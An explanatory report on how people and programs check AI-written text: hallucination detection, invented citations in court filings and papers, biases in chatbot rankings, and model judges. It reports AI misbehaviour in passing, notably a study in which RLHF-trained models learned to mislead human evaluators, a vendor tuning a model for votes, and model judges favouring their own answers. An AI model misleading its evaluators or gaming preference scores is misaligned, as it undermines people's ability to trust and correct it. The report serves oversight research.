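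Users still seem to rely on quality to spot false statements. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements made up by a language model. Of these, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. But people can report only the hallucinations they notice, and they are most likely to miss the well-written ones.

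Easy reading may also make people more confident. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people editing scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits when an AI had written the original, and most of the difference disappeared after accounting for how readable they found the text. Being confident in one's edits is not the same as believing the text, but a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It found that fluent, professional-sounding hallucinations were more likely to mislead people.

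In that experiment, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, 2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they checked AI descriptions of pictures. Each person looked at a picture for six seconds, read a one-sentence description word by word, and judged whether it matched. Half of the descriptions contained a hallucination. People judged 84% of the descriptions correctly, a high score, but they had only one sentence to check at a time and had just seen the picture.

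When people caught a false word, their brains responded more strongly to it than to accurate words, starting around a tenth of a second after it appeared. False words that they missed produced no such early increase. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* reports a similar eye-tracking result, in which transposition errors disrupted reading only in sentences that people judged ungrammatical. These results suggest that people who miss an error usually fail to notice anything odd, rather than noticing it and dismissing it. If so, telling reviewers to follow up whatever seems suspicious won't help with the errors they miss.

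### Highlighting suspect passages

Shafto's bold italics show how much highlighting could help if it marked every error and nothing else. Nobody can mark errors in new AI output that way without first finding them, so highlights have to rely on another signal, such as the model's confidence.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw only the answers. A second saw each word shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. A third saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw one score for the whole answer.

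The shading raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% of cases but did not improve their accuracy, which was 66% without shading and 65% with it. In all four groups, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. The shading is easy to see but is a poor guide to errors. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong, which would leave many errors unshaded. A model may also assign a low probability to a correct but unusual surname and shade it dark red.

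The diagram led people to check less. Those who saw it clicked on links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw only the answers. They seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking outside sources, and their accuracy was no better.

Other ways of showing confidence have had limited effects too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Indicators of confidence or sources only slightly changed how accurate the answers seemed. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer. The paper also cites an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

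Highlights can instead show where an answer came from. *HoT* (2025) has a model mark the facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. When 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems, the highlights made them faster, but also more likely to accept wrong answers. Readers can easily see that a highlighted number appears in both places, but not whether the model used it correctly.

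Showing how a figure was calculated seems more promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses website visits and lets readers hover over a figure to see the steps behind it. In the paper's example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users put something in their cart and left without checking out. The steps show that 67.3% of all visitors added an item and 36% went on to the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all visitors. Among people who had put something in their cart, about 47% left (31.3 ÷ 67.3). A reader could easily confuse the two shares, and the wording of the claim would not reveal the mistake.

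Law and colleagues then asked 90 people to judge claims, some with planted errors. People who could see these steps rated the wrong claims as less accurate than people who saw computer code or no explanation did. In a separate experiment in which every claim was correct, the steps made claims seem more accurate than no explanation did. The experiments measured how accurate claims seemed, not how many errors people caught, but the steps shifted ratings in the right direction for both true and false claims, which the red shading did not do.

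The steps save the reader from reconstructing the calculation, but the reader still has to understand it. Outside evidence can help in a similar way. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people detected more hallucinations when they could compare the AI's answers with web search results. They also thought less of the AI once they saw how often it was wrong, so a company that makes its chatbot's errors easier to find may make it less popular.

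## Checking references in court filings and research papers

A reference makes a claim easier to review by telling the reader where to look. That helps only if the source exists and backs the claim, and AI-written text can fail on both counts. A brief in a Georgia divorce case, for example, cited *Blasingame v. Blasingame*, 249 Ga. 791 (1982), as a decision upholding "service by publication", which means notifying someone of a lawsuit through a public notice, usually in a newspaper. A careful reader could check that citation in three ways:

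| Check | What the reader does | Result for *Blasingame* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the work exist? | Looks up the volume and page | It exists |
| Are its details and quotations right? | Compares names, dates and quoted words with the original | The details are right |
| Does it support the statement? | Reads the decision | It has nothing to do with service by publication |

Checking that a reference exists and that its details are correct is mostly a surface check. A program can look up page 791 of volume 249 of the Georgia Reports and compare the names and year with the record. It can also search for a quotation if it has the full text. Checking whether the decision supports the brief's claim about it is a meaning check, because the reader has to understand both.

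Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup service that checks citations against more than 18 million in a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. To catch a real case that doesn't support the point it's cited for, Hicks recommends reading the case carefully. Lawyers also have to know whether a later court has overturned a decision. They can look this up in a "citator", which usually comes with a paid subscription.

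### Invented cases in court

*Mata v. Avianca* made invented citations notorious in 2023. Two New York lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to find precedents for a personal injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and text from the model that produced a reference can't confirm that the reference exists. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

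The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The list can't show what share of all filings contain invented material, because it covers only those that a court noticed and discussed. In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, 885 of them from people representing themselves and 587 from lawyers.

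The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models. However, the latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, at least 33 of those cases were decided before October.

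In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge did not catch invented cases in a filing. A husband obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife by publication. The wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The husband's lawyer filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The judge refused the wife's request in an order that relied on two of them.

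The husband's lawyer appears to have written the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly have lawyers draft their orders. When the wife appealed and pointed out that the two cases did not exist, the lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, seven to invented cases and four to real cases unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 on the lawyer.

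Neither the lawyer nor the judge seems to have looked up the two cases, though doing so takes only a few minutes. The appeal court made no finding on how the cases got into the order, but there are several plausible reasons why nobody checked them. An invented citation has the same form as a real one, so nothing on the page prompts a reader to look it up. The prevalence effect probably plays a part too, since most citations are to real cases. Responsibility was also divided. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft may assume that the lawyer has checked it, and the lawyer may assume that the software has.

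In both cases, the opponent had the strongest reason to check. The wife in *Shahid* stood to win by exposing the fake citations, and the airline's lawyers were among those who questioned the citations in *Mata*. Academic peer review has no such opponent. Reviewers gain little from looking up forty references, and the authors face most of the consequences if one turns out to be false.

### Looking up references in research papers

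Peer reviewers catch some invented references. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected submissions to its 2026 conference after reviewers found such references. But during its final checks, ACL found more of them in over 100 papers it had already accepted.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, used a program called RefChecker to audit accepted papers at four conferences on machine learning and computer security. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong. A wrong year or venue did not count. As Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, explains, the program works in three stages:

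1. It looks for each reference in five databases of academic work. It flags the reference if it finds no match, if the link or identifier fails or leads to a different paper, or if fewer than 60% of the authors match on a reference that names at least three.
2. A language model searches the web for a page devoted to the flagged work. An entry in another paper's reference list is not enough.
3. If the model finds a likely match, the program compares the title, authors and year again before clearing the reference.

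In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. Naito (2026) cites this figure in *Flow-by-Flow* to argue for caps on submissions. The suspect references were usually fewer than 1% of all references, but even some award-winning papers had them. One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper, so the cost hardly explains why conferences had not checked.

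#### False alarms

Dealing with the program's mistakes takes more work than running it. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker and four similar tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, but it still flagged 20 sound references and caught only 18 of the faulty ones.

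Nearly a third of the references in that test were faulty. If only ten in a thousand were, RefChecker would, at the same rates, catch nearly all ten but wrongly flag about 500 others, so only about one flag in fifty would be right. Many flags are easy to dismiss, though. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that RefChecker, run on 26 of the paper's own references, gave 19 warnings, all for harmless differences such as a preprint that had since appeared in a journal. The one-in-twenty figure leaves out such differences, so it should be much more reliable than the tool's raw warnings.

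Automated audits can still go badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter retracted that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had dropped spaces when reading the PDF files and run identifiers into the text that followed, so real references looked invented. İlter then read the references from the authors' source files, checked the doubtful ones by hand, and found that only 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were invented.

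Nine of the 13 invented references combined parts of real publications. One had the correct identifier for a real paper called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so a reviewer who finds one invented reference has good reason to examine the paper's other references closely.

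Measured rates also depend on which references an audit includes. A study in *The Lancet* found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is about 0.004%. Badalova and Mayr describe another audit, by Zhao and colleagues, that estimated 0.27% for 2025 in the same archive. The *Lancet* team verified only references with a standard identifier, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. Zhao's team searched for titles instead. Both found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

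#### Proving that a work does not exist

Showing that a cited work doesn't exist takes longer than confirming that it does, because one good match is enough to confirm it, while a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. When database searches fail, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes searching the web by hand and then checking the cited pages of the journal or proceedings. *GhostCite* (2026) had to go through the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference to confirm that a paper called "Heimdallr" was not there. The reference appeared in a paper at USENIX Security 2022, which was held before ChatGPT's release, so not every untraceable reference comes from a chatbot.

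*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that a conservative hand check of 464 suspicious references in computing education research confirmed only 30 as invented. One had a real title and the right venue, but every author was wrong. The named authors were all prominent in the field, which would make the mistake hard to spot by eye.

### Whether the source supports the claim

SourceCheckup, a program that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, splits a model's answer to a medical question into separate statements and has a language model judge whether the cited pages support each one. The team ran it on about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models and found that between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported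 statement. The program agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. The models tested are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

Problems remain in 2026, however. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports on a study by Haus Research of the AI search engine Perplexity. Of 1,826 citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies, 34.7% led to pages that would not open or that contained none of the cited figures. This test is looser than SourceCheckup's, because a page can contain the cited figure and still fail to support the claim, for example if the figure is last year's revenue and the answer gives it as this year's. But the test also counts pages that won't open as failures, and some of those may have supported the claim.

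*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program that checks a research paper's citations from start to finish. It finds each sentence with a citation, looks for the cited work, picks out the relevant passages and rates the claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or undetermined. The median paper had 39 references and 60.5 claims, and took 11 minutes to check.

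The program's verdict matched a human annotator's on 71% of 145 citations from eight papers. In most disagreements the program was too cautious, typically choosing "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". That is the safer mistake, but it sends the reviewer to check sources that do support the claim. The 71% figure also doesn't measure how many unsupported claims the program would miss, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

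Part of the difficulty is finding the right passage. In a test on 100 citations from biomedical papers, the program's verdicts were right 72–73% of the time when it received the passages that experts had marked, but only 59–64% when it used the three passages it ranked highest. Those scores counted partial support as support. On a similar set, treating partial support as insufficient evidence cut the score from 72% to 32%, so the result depends heavily on how much support the reviewer requires. A paper that found an effect in mice partly supports a claim about "patients", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is enough.

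The program often can't get the source. Mocan and colleagues retrieved the full text for 86% of references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing works had no free copy online. A human reviewer without a subscription would face the same problem.

### A worked example with 40 references

Suppose a reviewer receives a paper with 40 references, each cited once. Two are invented, and six are real but don't support the claims that cite them. The example uses two seconds per lookup, the slower end of the range Russinovich gives for RefChecker with a database access key. The hand-checking times are assumptions. The example also assumes that the program flags both invented references and half of the 38 real ones, which is about the rate of false alarms in Badalova and Mayr's test.

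| Check | Work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence, by program | 40 × 2 seconds | 1 min 20 s |
| Existence, flagged references by hand | 21 × 2 minutes (assumed) | 42 min |
| Details and quotations | 38 × 3 minutes (assumed) | 1 h 54 min |
| Support | 38 × 12 minutes (assumed) | 7 h 36 min |

The whole job takes more than ten hours, about three-quarters of it spent checking whether the references support the claims. A reviewer who stops after checking that the references exist spends about 43 minutes and finds two of the eight bad ones. Checking details might take nearly two more hours without turning up any of the other six, because an accurate reference can still be irrelevant. A real paper would probably take longer to check, since Mocan and colleagues found about one and a half claims per reference.

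With one hour to spend on support, the reviewer could read five of the 38 remaining sources. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance that they include at least one of the six bad ones is

1 − (32/38 × 31/37 × 30/36 × 29/35 × 28/34) ≈ 60%.

That may be enough to decide whether to trust the authors, but it leaves most of the bad references in place. RefVerifier could help the reviewer choose what to read. At its average success rate, it would find the full text of about 22 of the 38 sources, leaving 16 for the reviewer to track down.

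### After the invented references are gone

Removing invented references can make a document look much better than it is. Without its seven invented cases, the appeal brief in *Shahid* would have had eight citations, all to real cases but four of them irrelevant. A judge who heard that every citation had passed a lookup might trust the brief more.

Deleting a false reference also leaves the claim that relied on it unsupported. Vaquill reports that the court in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* found that deleting invented cases while keeping the statements of law they supposedly supported was not a correction, and called it a cover-up. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of the firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.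 That made the error harder to find, because anyone with the text of a decision can search it for a quotation, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the decision.

If more people check that references exist, real but irrelevant ones will make up a larger share of the remaining faults, even if their number stays the same. Four of the eleven bad citations in the *Shahid* brief were of this kind, and a lookup would have removed the other seven, leaving only these four. A November headline in *Texas Lawyer*, which Robert links to, suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations, but their share could have grown without any increase in their number.

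Their number could rise as well, because the penalties fall mainly on invented references. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has hired a company to screen submissions for invented references, according to Fortune (2026), and the preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. An author who needs a reference and worries that someone will look it up can cite a real paper on roughly the right topic. Chatbot makers have a similar incentive, since readers tend to favour answers with more citations.

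Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI search tools for academic papers. He found that the tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining faults are small errors in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. Retrieval could also make the second fault less common, since a model that has a paper's text can base its claim on what the paper says.

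Court records are unlikely to settle the matter, because courts will notice a smaller share of irrelevant cases than of invented ones. Anyone can find an invented case by looking it up, but finding an irrelevant one requires reading the decision. A better test would be to sample filings at random from successive years and have lawyers read every cited case. At 12 minutes per citation, 100 filings with 15 citations each would take 300 hours.

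## Comparing and scoring chatbot answers

Checking the sources behind an answer can take hours, so AI developers often ask people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which is much quicker. Ranking sites use these choices to compare chatbots, and developers use them for training. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people would choose, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly.

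The best-known ranking site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor votes before finding out which models they were. By February 2026, Arena had more than five million votes.

Suppose a visitor asks how long to keep old tax records. One answer gives the right period in two sentences, and the other gives the wrong period under three headings, with six links. The visitor doesn't know the rule, so they would have to look it up to vote on accuracy, and the site doesn't require that. But they can see immediately which answer is longer and has more links. The site records the vote the same way whether the visitor checked the meaning or only glanced at the surface.

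### Length, citations and tone

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. The estimated coefficients were 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations, where zero means no association.

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether voters were rewarding good sourcing. They took about 800 conversations and had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which is nearly the same. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, and chatbots that cite more may also be better in other ways. But if many voters had opened the links, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones.

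Researchers seem to treat citations differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. After accounting for length and content, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 choices, annotators with PhD-level training were also less likely to choose answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Despite their expertise, these annotators strongly favoured longer answers.

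Tone matters too, though less than length. In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a model to label the tone of Chatbot Arena answers for their paper *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Part of that gap may exist because better models also write more cheerfully. In a regression that also included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

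### How ranking sites adjust for style

Most ranking sites turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, β. The chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends on the gap between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Equal strengths give each chatbot a 50% chance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that then ran Chatbot Arena added style to the formula:

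P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two lengths by their sum, then rescaled the result so that the effect of length could be compared with the effects of headings, lists and bold text. Fitting β and γ together to all the votes gives an estimate of how each chatbot would do if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting.

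LMSYS found a γ of 0.249 for length. Suppose A's answers are 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and B's are 200. The difference divided by the sum is 400/800 = 0.5. If the typical spread of that ratio is 0.25, then z is 0.5/0.25 = 2, and γz is about 0.5. At these lengths, A would win 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 62% of the votes even if the two chatbots were equally strong.

Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, which is a total advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Length contributes 0.5, so β_A − β_B = 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095, and at equal lengths A would win about 48% of the time. Adjusting for length therefore moves A from above B to below it in the ranking.

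Such reversals occurred in the real rankings from August 2024:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression and 0.031 when LMSYS controlled for length, which suggests that answers with lists won largely because they were longer.

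The adjustment can also remove credit that a chatbot deserves. As LMSYS acknowledges, an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and more likely to be right. The regression can't separate votes for the extra length from votes for the extra content.

Sites also have to decide which influences to remove. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped adjusting its search ranking for style by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 it began correcting for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

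Developers have a reason to aim for whatever wins votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It was one of the models that ranked lower when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

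### False answers that people accept

People can vote for long answers without coming to believe anything false. Two earlier experiments tested more directly whether style and training make errors harder to notice.

Hosking and colleagues, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to rate them and mark any errors. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertive wording distorted their judgments of how many factual errors an answer contained. Their overall ratings reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on such ratings makes models more assertive.

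Wen and colleagues tested the effect of that training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. One task used questions about long passages (QuALITY), and the other used programming problems (APPS). After training on human approval, the models were no better at either task, but the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs.

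The models misled people without being told to, because their training rewarded approval, and people approve of answers that look right whether or not they are. The ten-minute limit probably contributed, since a person with an hour could reread the passage, but most people would spend less than ten minutes on a vote.

Both experiments used models that are now old. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, but recent evidence suggests that presentation still sways people. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes on data analyses by twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Users supplied their own data and questions, and the models wrote reports averaging 13 pages. Reports with more charts and tables won more often, even after the researchers adjusted for which model wrote them and for other features such as length. Word count made no clear difference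 after these adjustments.

Sun and colleagues then had three AI models judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 of them, the models agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, compared with 68% to 78% for the individual models. In one case, a user preferred the survival analysis that had stronger charts, but all three models preferred the other one. Two of the models explained that the analysis they chose dealt properly with people whose survival time was still unknown and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

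That comparison probably makes the models look better than they should, because they also decided which reports were more correct. With only 37 pairs, the users' 40.5% is also consistent with choosing at random. But even random votes would be a poor way to identify correct analyses.

A much larger audit supports this. On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its system splits each answer into separate claims, leaves out opinions and anything it can't verify online, and uses AI search agents to estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. It has processed over two million claims. In ordinary chats, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about 50% of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to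 cluster in the same answers.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people like a model and how factual it is. By default, the new ranking weights factuality at 25% and votes at 75%.

### When style is part of quality

Arena argues that rewarding style is reasonable because a chatbot has to communicate well. Many votes support this. In the tone data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.156 for simple factual questions, less than half the overall figure, so people don't always want the longest answer. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet may reasonably prefer a report with charts that quickly show the main result.

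Accuracy alone would also be a bad target, because a chatbot that refuses to answer makes no false claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes fact-checking as very pedantic and gives this as a reason not to rank models by factuality alone.

Raters should consider style when judging how useful an answer is, but they shouldn't use it to judge whether the answer is true. Adjusting scores for length penalises useful explanation as much as padding. Scoring accuracy separately avoids this, as long as somebody has the resources to check the claims.

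### Scoring answers by shared words

Researchers have long used programs to score answers more cheaply. The simplest compare the words in an answer with those in a reference answer that someone has already written. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily side by side. It then combines the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. With the reference "The treaty was signed in 1848", three possible answers would score as follows:

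| Answer | True? | Words in sequence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The treaty was signed in 1849 | No | 5 | 0.83 |
| In 1848 | Yes | 2 | 0.50 |
| It was 1848, when both governments finally agreed to end the war | Yes | 2 | 0.22 |

The false answer scores highest because it differs from the reference by only one word. The last answer gives the right year but scores lowest because most of its words aren't in the reference.

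This causes trouble when researchers use the scores to label answers as hallucinations and then test detection programs against those labels. If long, correct answers get low scores, a detector can do well just by flagging long answers. Janiak and colleagues re-examined such tests in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) and found that scoring by word overlap often makes detectors look better than they are, and that simple rules based on length often matched or beat much more complex detectors.

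Length can therefore be a useful surface check for one collection of answers but may not work for another. For example, a rule that works because wrong answers to short trivia questions tend to ramble would be useless for ten-page reports.

### Language models as judges

A language model can instead read the answer and judge what it means. A model used this way is called a model judge. It can recognise that "In 1848" agrees with a longer sentence giving the same year, and that "1849" is wrong. Developers typically give the model a question, one or two answers and a set of criteria, and ask it to score an answer or choose between two.

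How often model judges agree with people depends on the task and the people's expertise, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The paper cites early research in which strong judges matched human preferences in over 80% of general chats. In the *DSArena* comparison, three recent models matched users' votes 66% to 67% of the time, which may be about as often as another person would. When three experts judged 100 pairs from *Search Arena*, they agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties.

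Agreement with human votes is the wrong test of a model's scoring if the voters overlooked errors, because the scores of a model that detected every false claim would often differ from their votes. It is more informative to compare a model with experts on a narrower question, as with SourceCheckup, which agreed with doctors 88% of the time.

Arena has also trained a model specifically to predict votes. In July 2026, Arena reported that the model predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5, and that the resulting rankings correlated above 0.98 with rankings from live votes. The model is therefore a very good substitute for voters, and its predictions presumably favor long answers as much as voters do.

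#### What sways the judges

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an automatic ranking whose judge favoured longer answers, using a regression much like the one used on Chatbot Arena. Hou and colleagues tested four open-weight judges, none of them among the strongest current models. On the set of 169 comparisons, three still preferred longer answers, by 6 to 11 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length. Human annotators preferred them more strongly, by 21 points. The fourth judge, trained specifically to evaluate answers, showed no significant preference.

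Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists while leaving the answers unchanged. The judges couldn't open the sources. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years made them choose the altered answer 6 to 20 points less often. Wrong years in the past lowered that rate more than years in the future, even though a paper from the future is impossible. Swapping the links so that they led to the wrong papers lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. Without access to the sources, even a model that understands the text can only judge whether the references look right.

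Model judges may also favour their own writing. In September 2026, Arena reported that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, that model, as judge, would choose them in 68%. Some of this preference may be justified, since a better model may write better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models were often right to prefer their own answers, but that the bias was more harmful when their answers were wrong.

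*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference when competing summaries had similar lengths, although it tested only one model on its own work and could have missed a small effect. Differences between judges were much larger. One judge rated a model's summaries 13 to 16 points above the consensus, while another rated the same model 10 to 15 points below it. The choice of judge can therefore affect the result, as the title of a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), indicates. In *DSArena*, the correlation between the judges' rankings and the users' ranking ranged from 0.46 to 0.64.

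### Checking the judges

With model judges, whether a meaning check is feasible no longer depends only on how much human time each item takes. If a person spent five minutes checking each of Arena's two million claims, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. No ranking site would pay for that, but AI agents have now checked the claims.

Measuring how often the AI is wrong still requires people. Arena adjusts its agents' probability estimates using a set of claims with verified labels. The people who supply such labels need expertise and enough time. UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense* describes research by Yixiao Song in which experts in seven fields, including history and biology, reliably identified factual errors that crowd workers and automatic scores often missed.

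People can measure an AI checker's error rate from a random sample, but the sample may have to be large. If the checker is wrong about 10% of the time, measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 claims (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02²). At five minutes per claim, that is about 72 hours of work.

But overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. When 87% of claims are true, a checker that called every claim true would be right 87% of the time and catch no false ones. Measuring how many false claims a checker misses takes a larger sample, because only about 110 of 860 claims would be false. If the checker missed 30% of those, the margin of error would be between eight and nine points. Narrowing it to two points would take about 2,000 false claims, which means checking about 15,500 claims, or 1,300 hours of work. That is still less than 1% of the time needed to check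 all two million by hand, but the sample covers only one checker and one mix of topics. Arena's audit found that answers about law and government were the least factual, so a site that wanted to rely on the checker for legal claims would need a separate sample of them.

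## Doctors checking AI-written messages and notes

Doctors should be good at catching AI mistakes because they know the subject, the text is usually short, and they can often check the facts against the patient's record. But they are busy, and a mistake they miss can injure someone.

Doctors review AI drafts mainly in two situations. When a patient messages the clinic through its website (the patient portal), an AI drafts a reply, which the doctor can send, edit or replace. After a consultation, a program called an AI scribe turns a recording of the conversation into a medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Similar programs summarise old records or a hospital stay.

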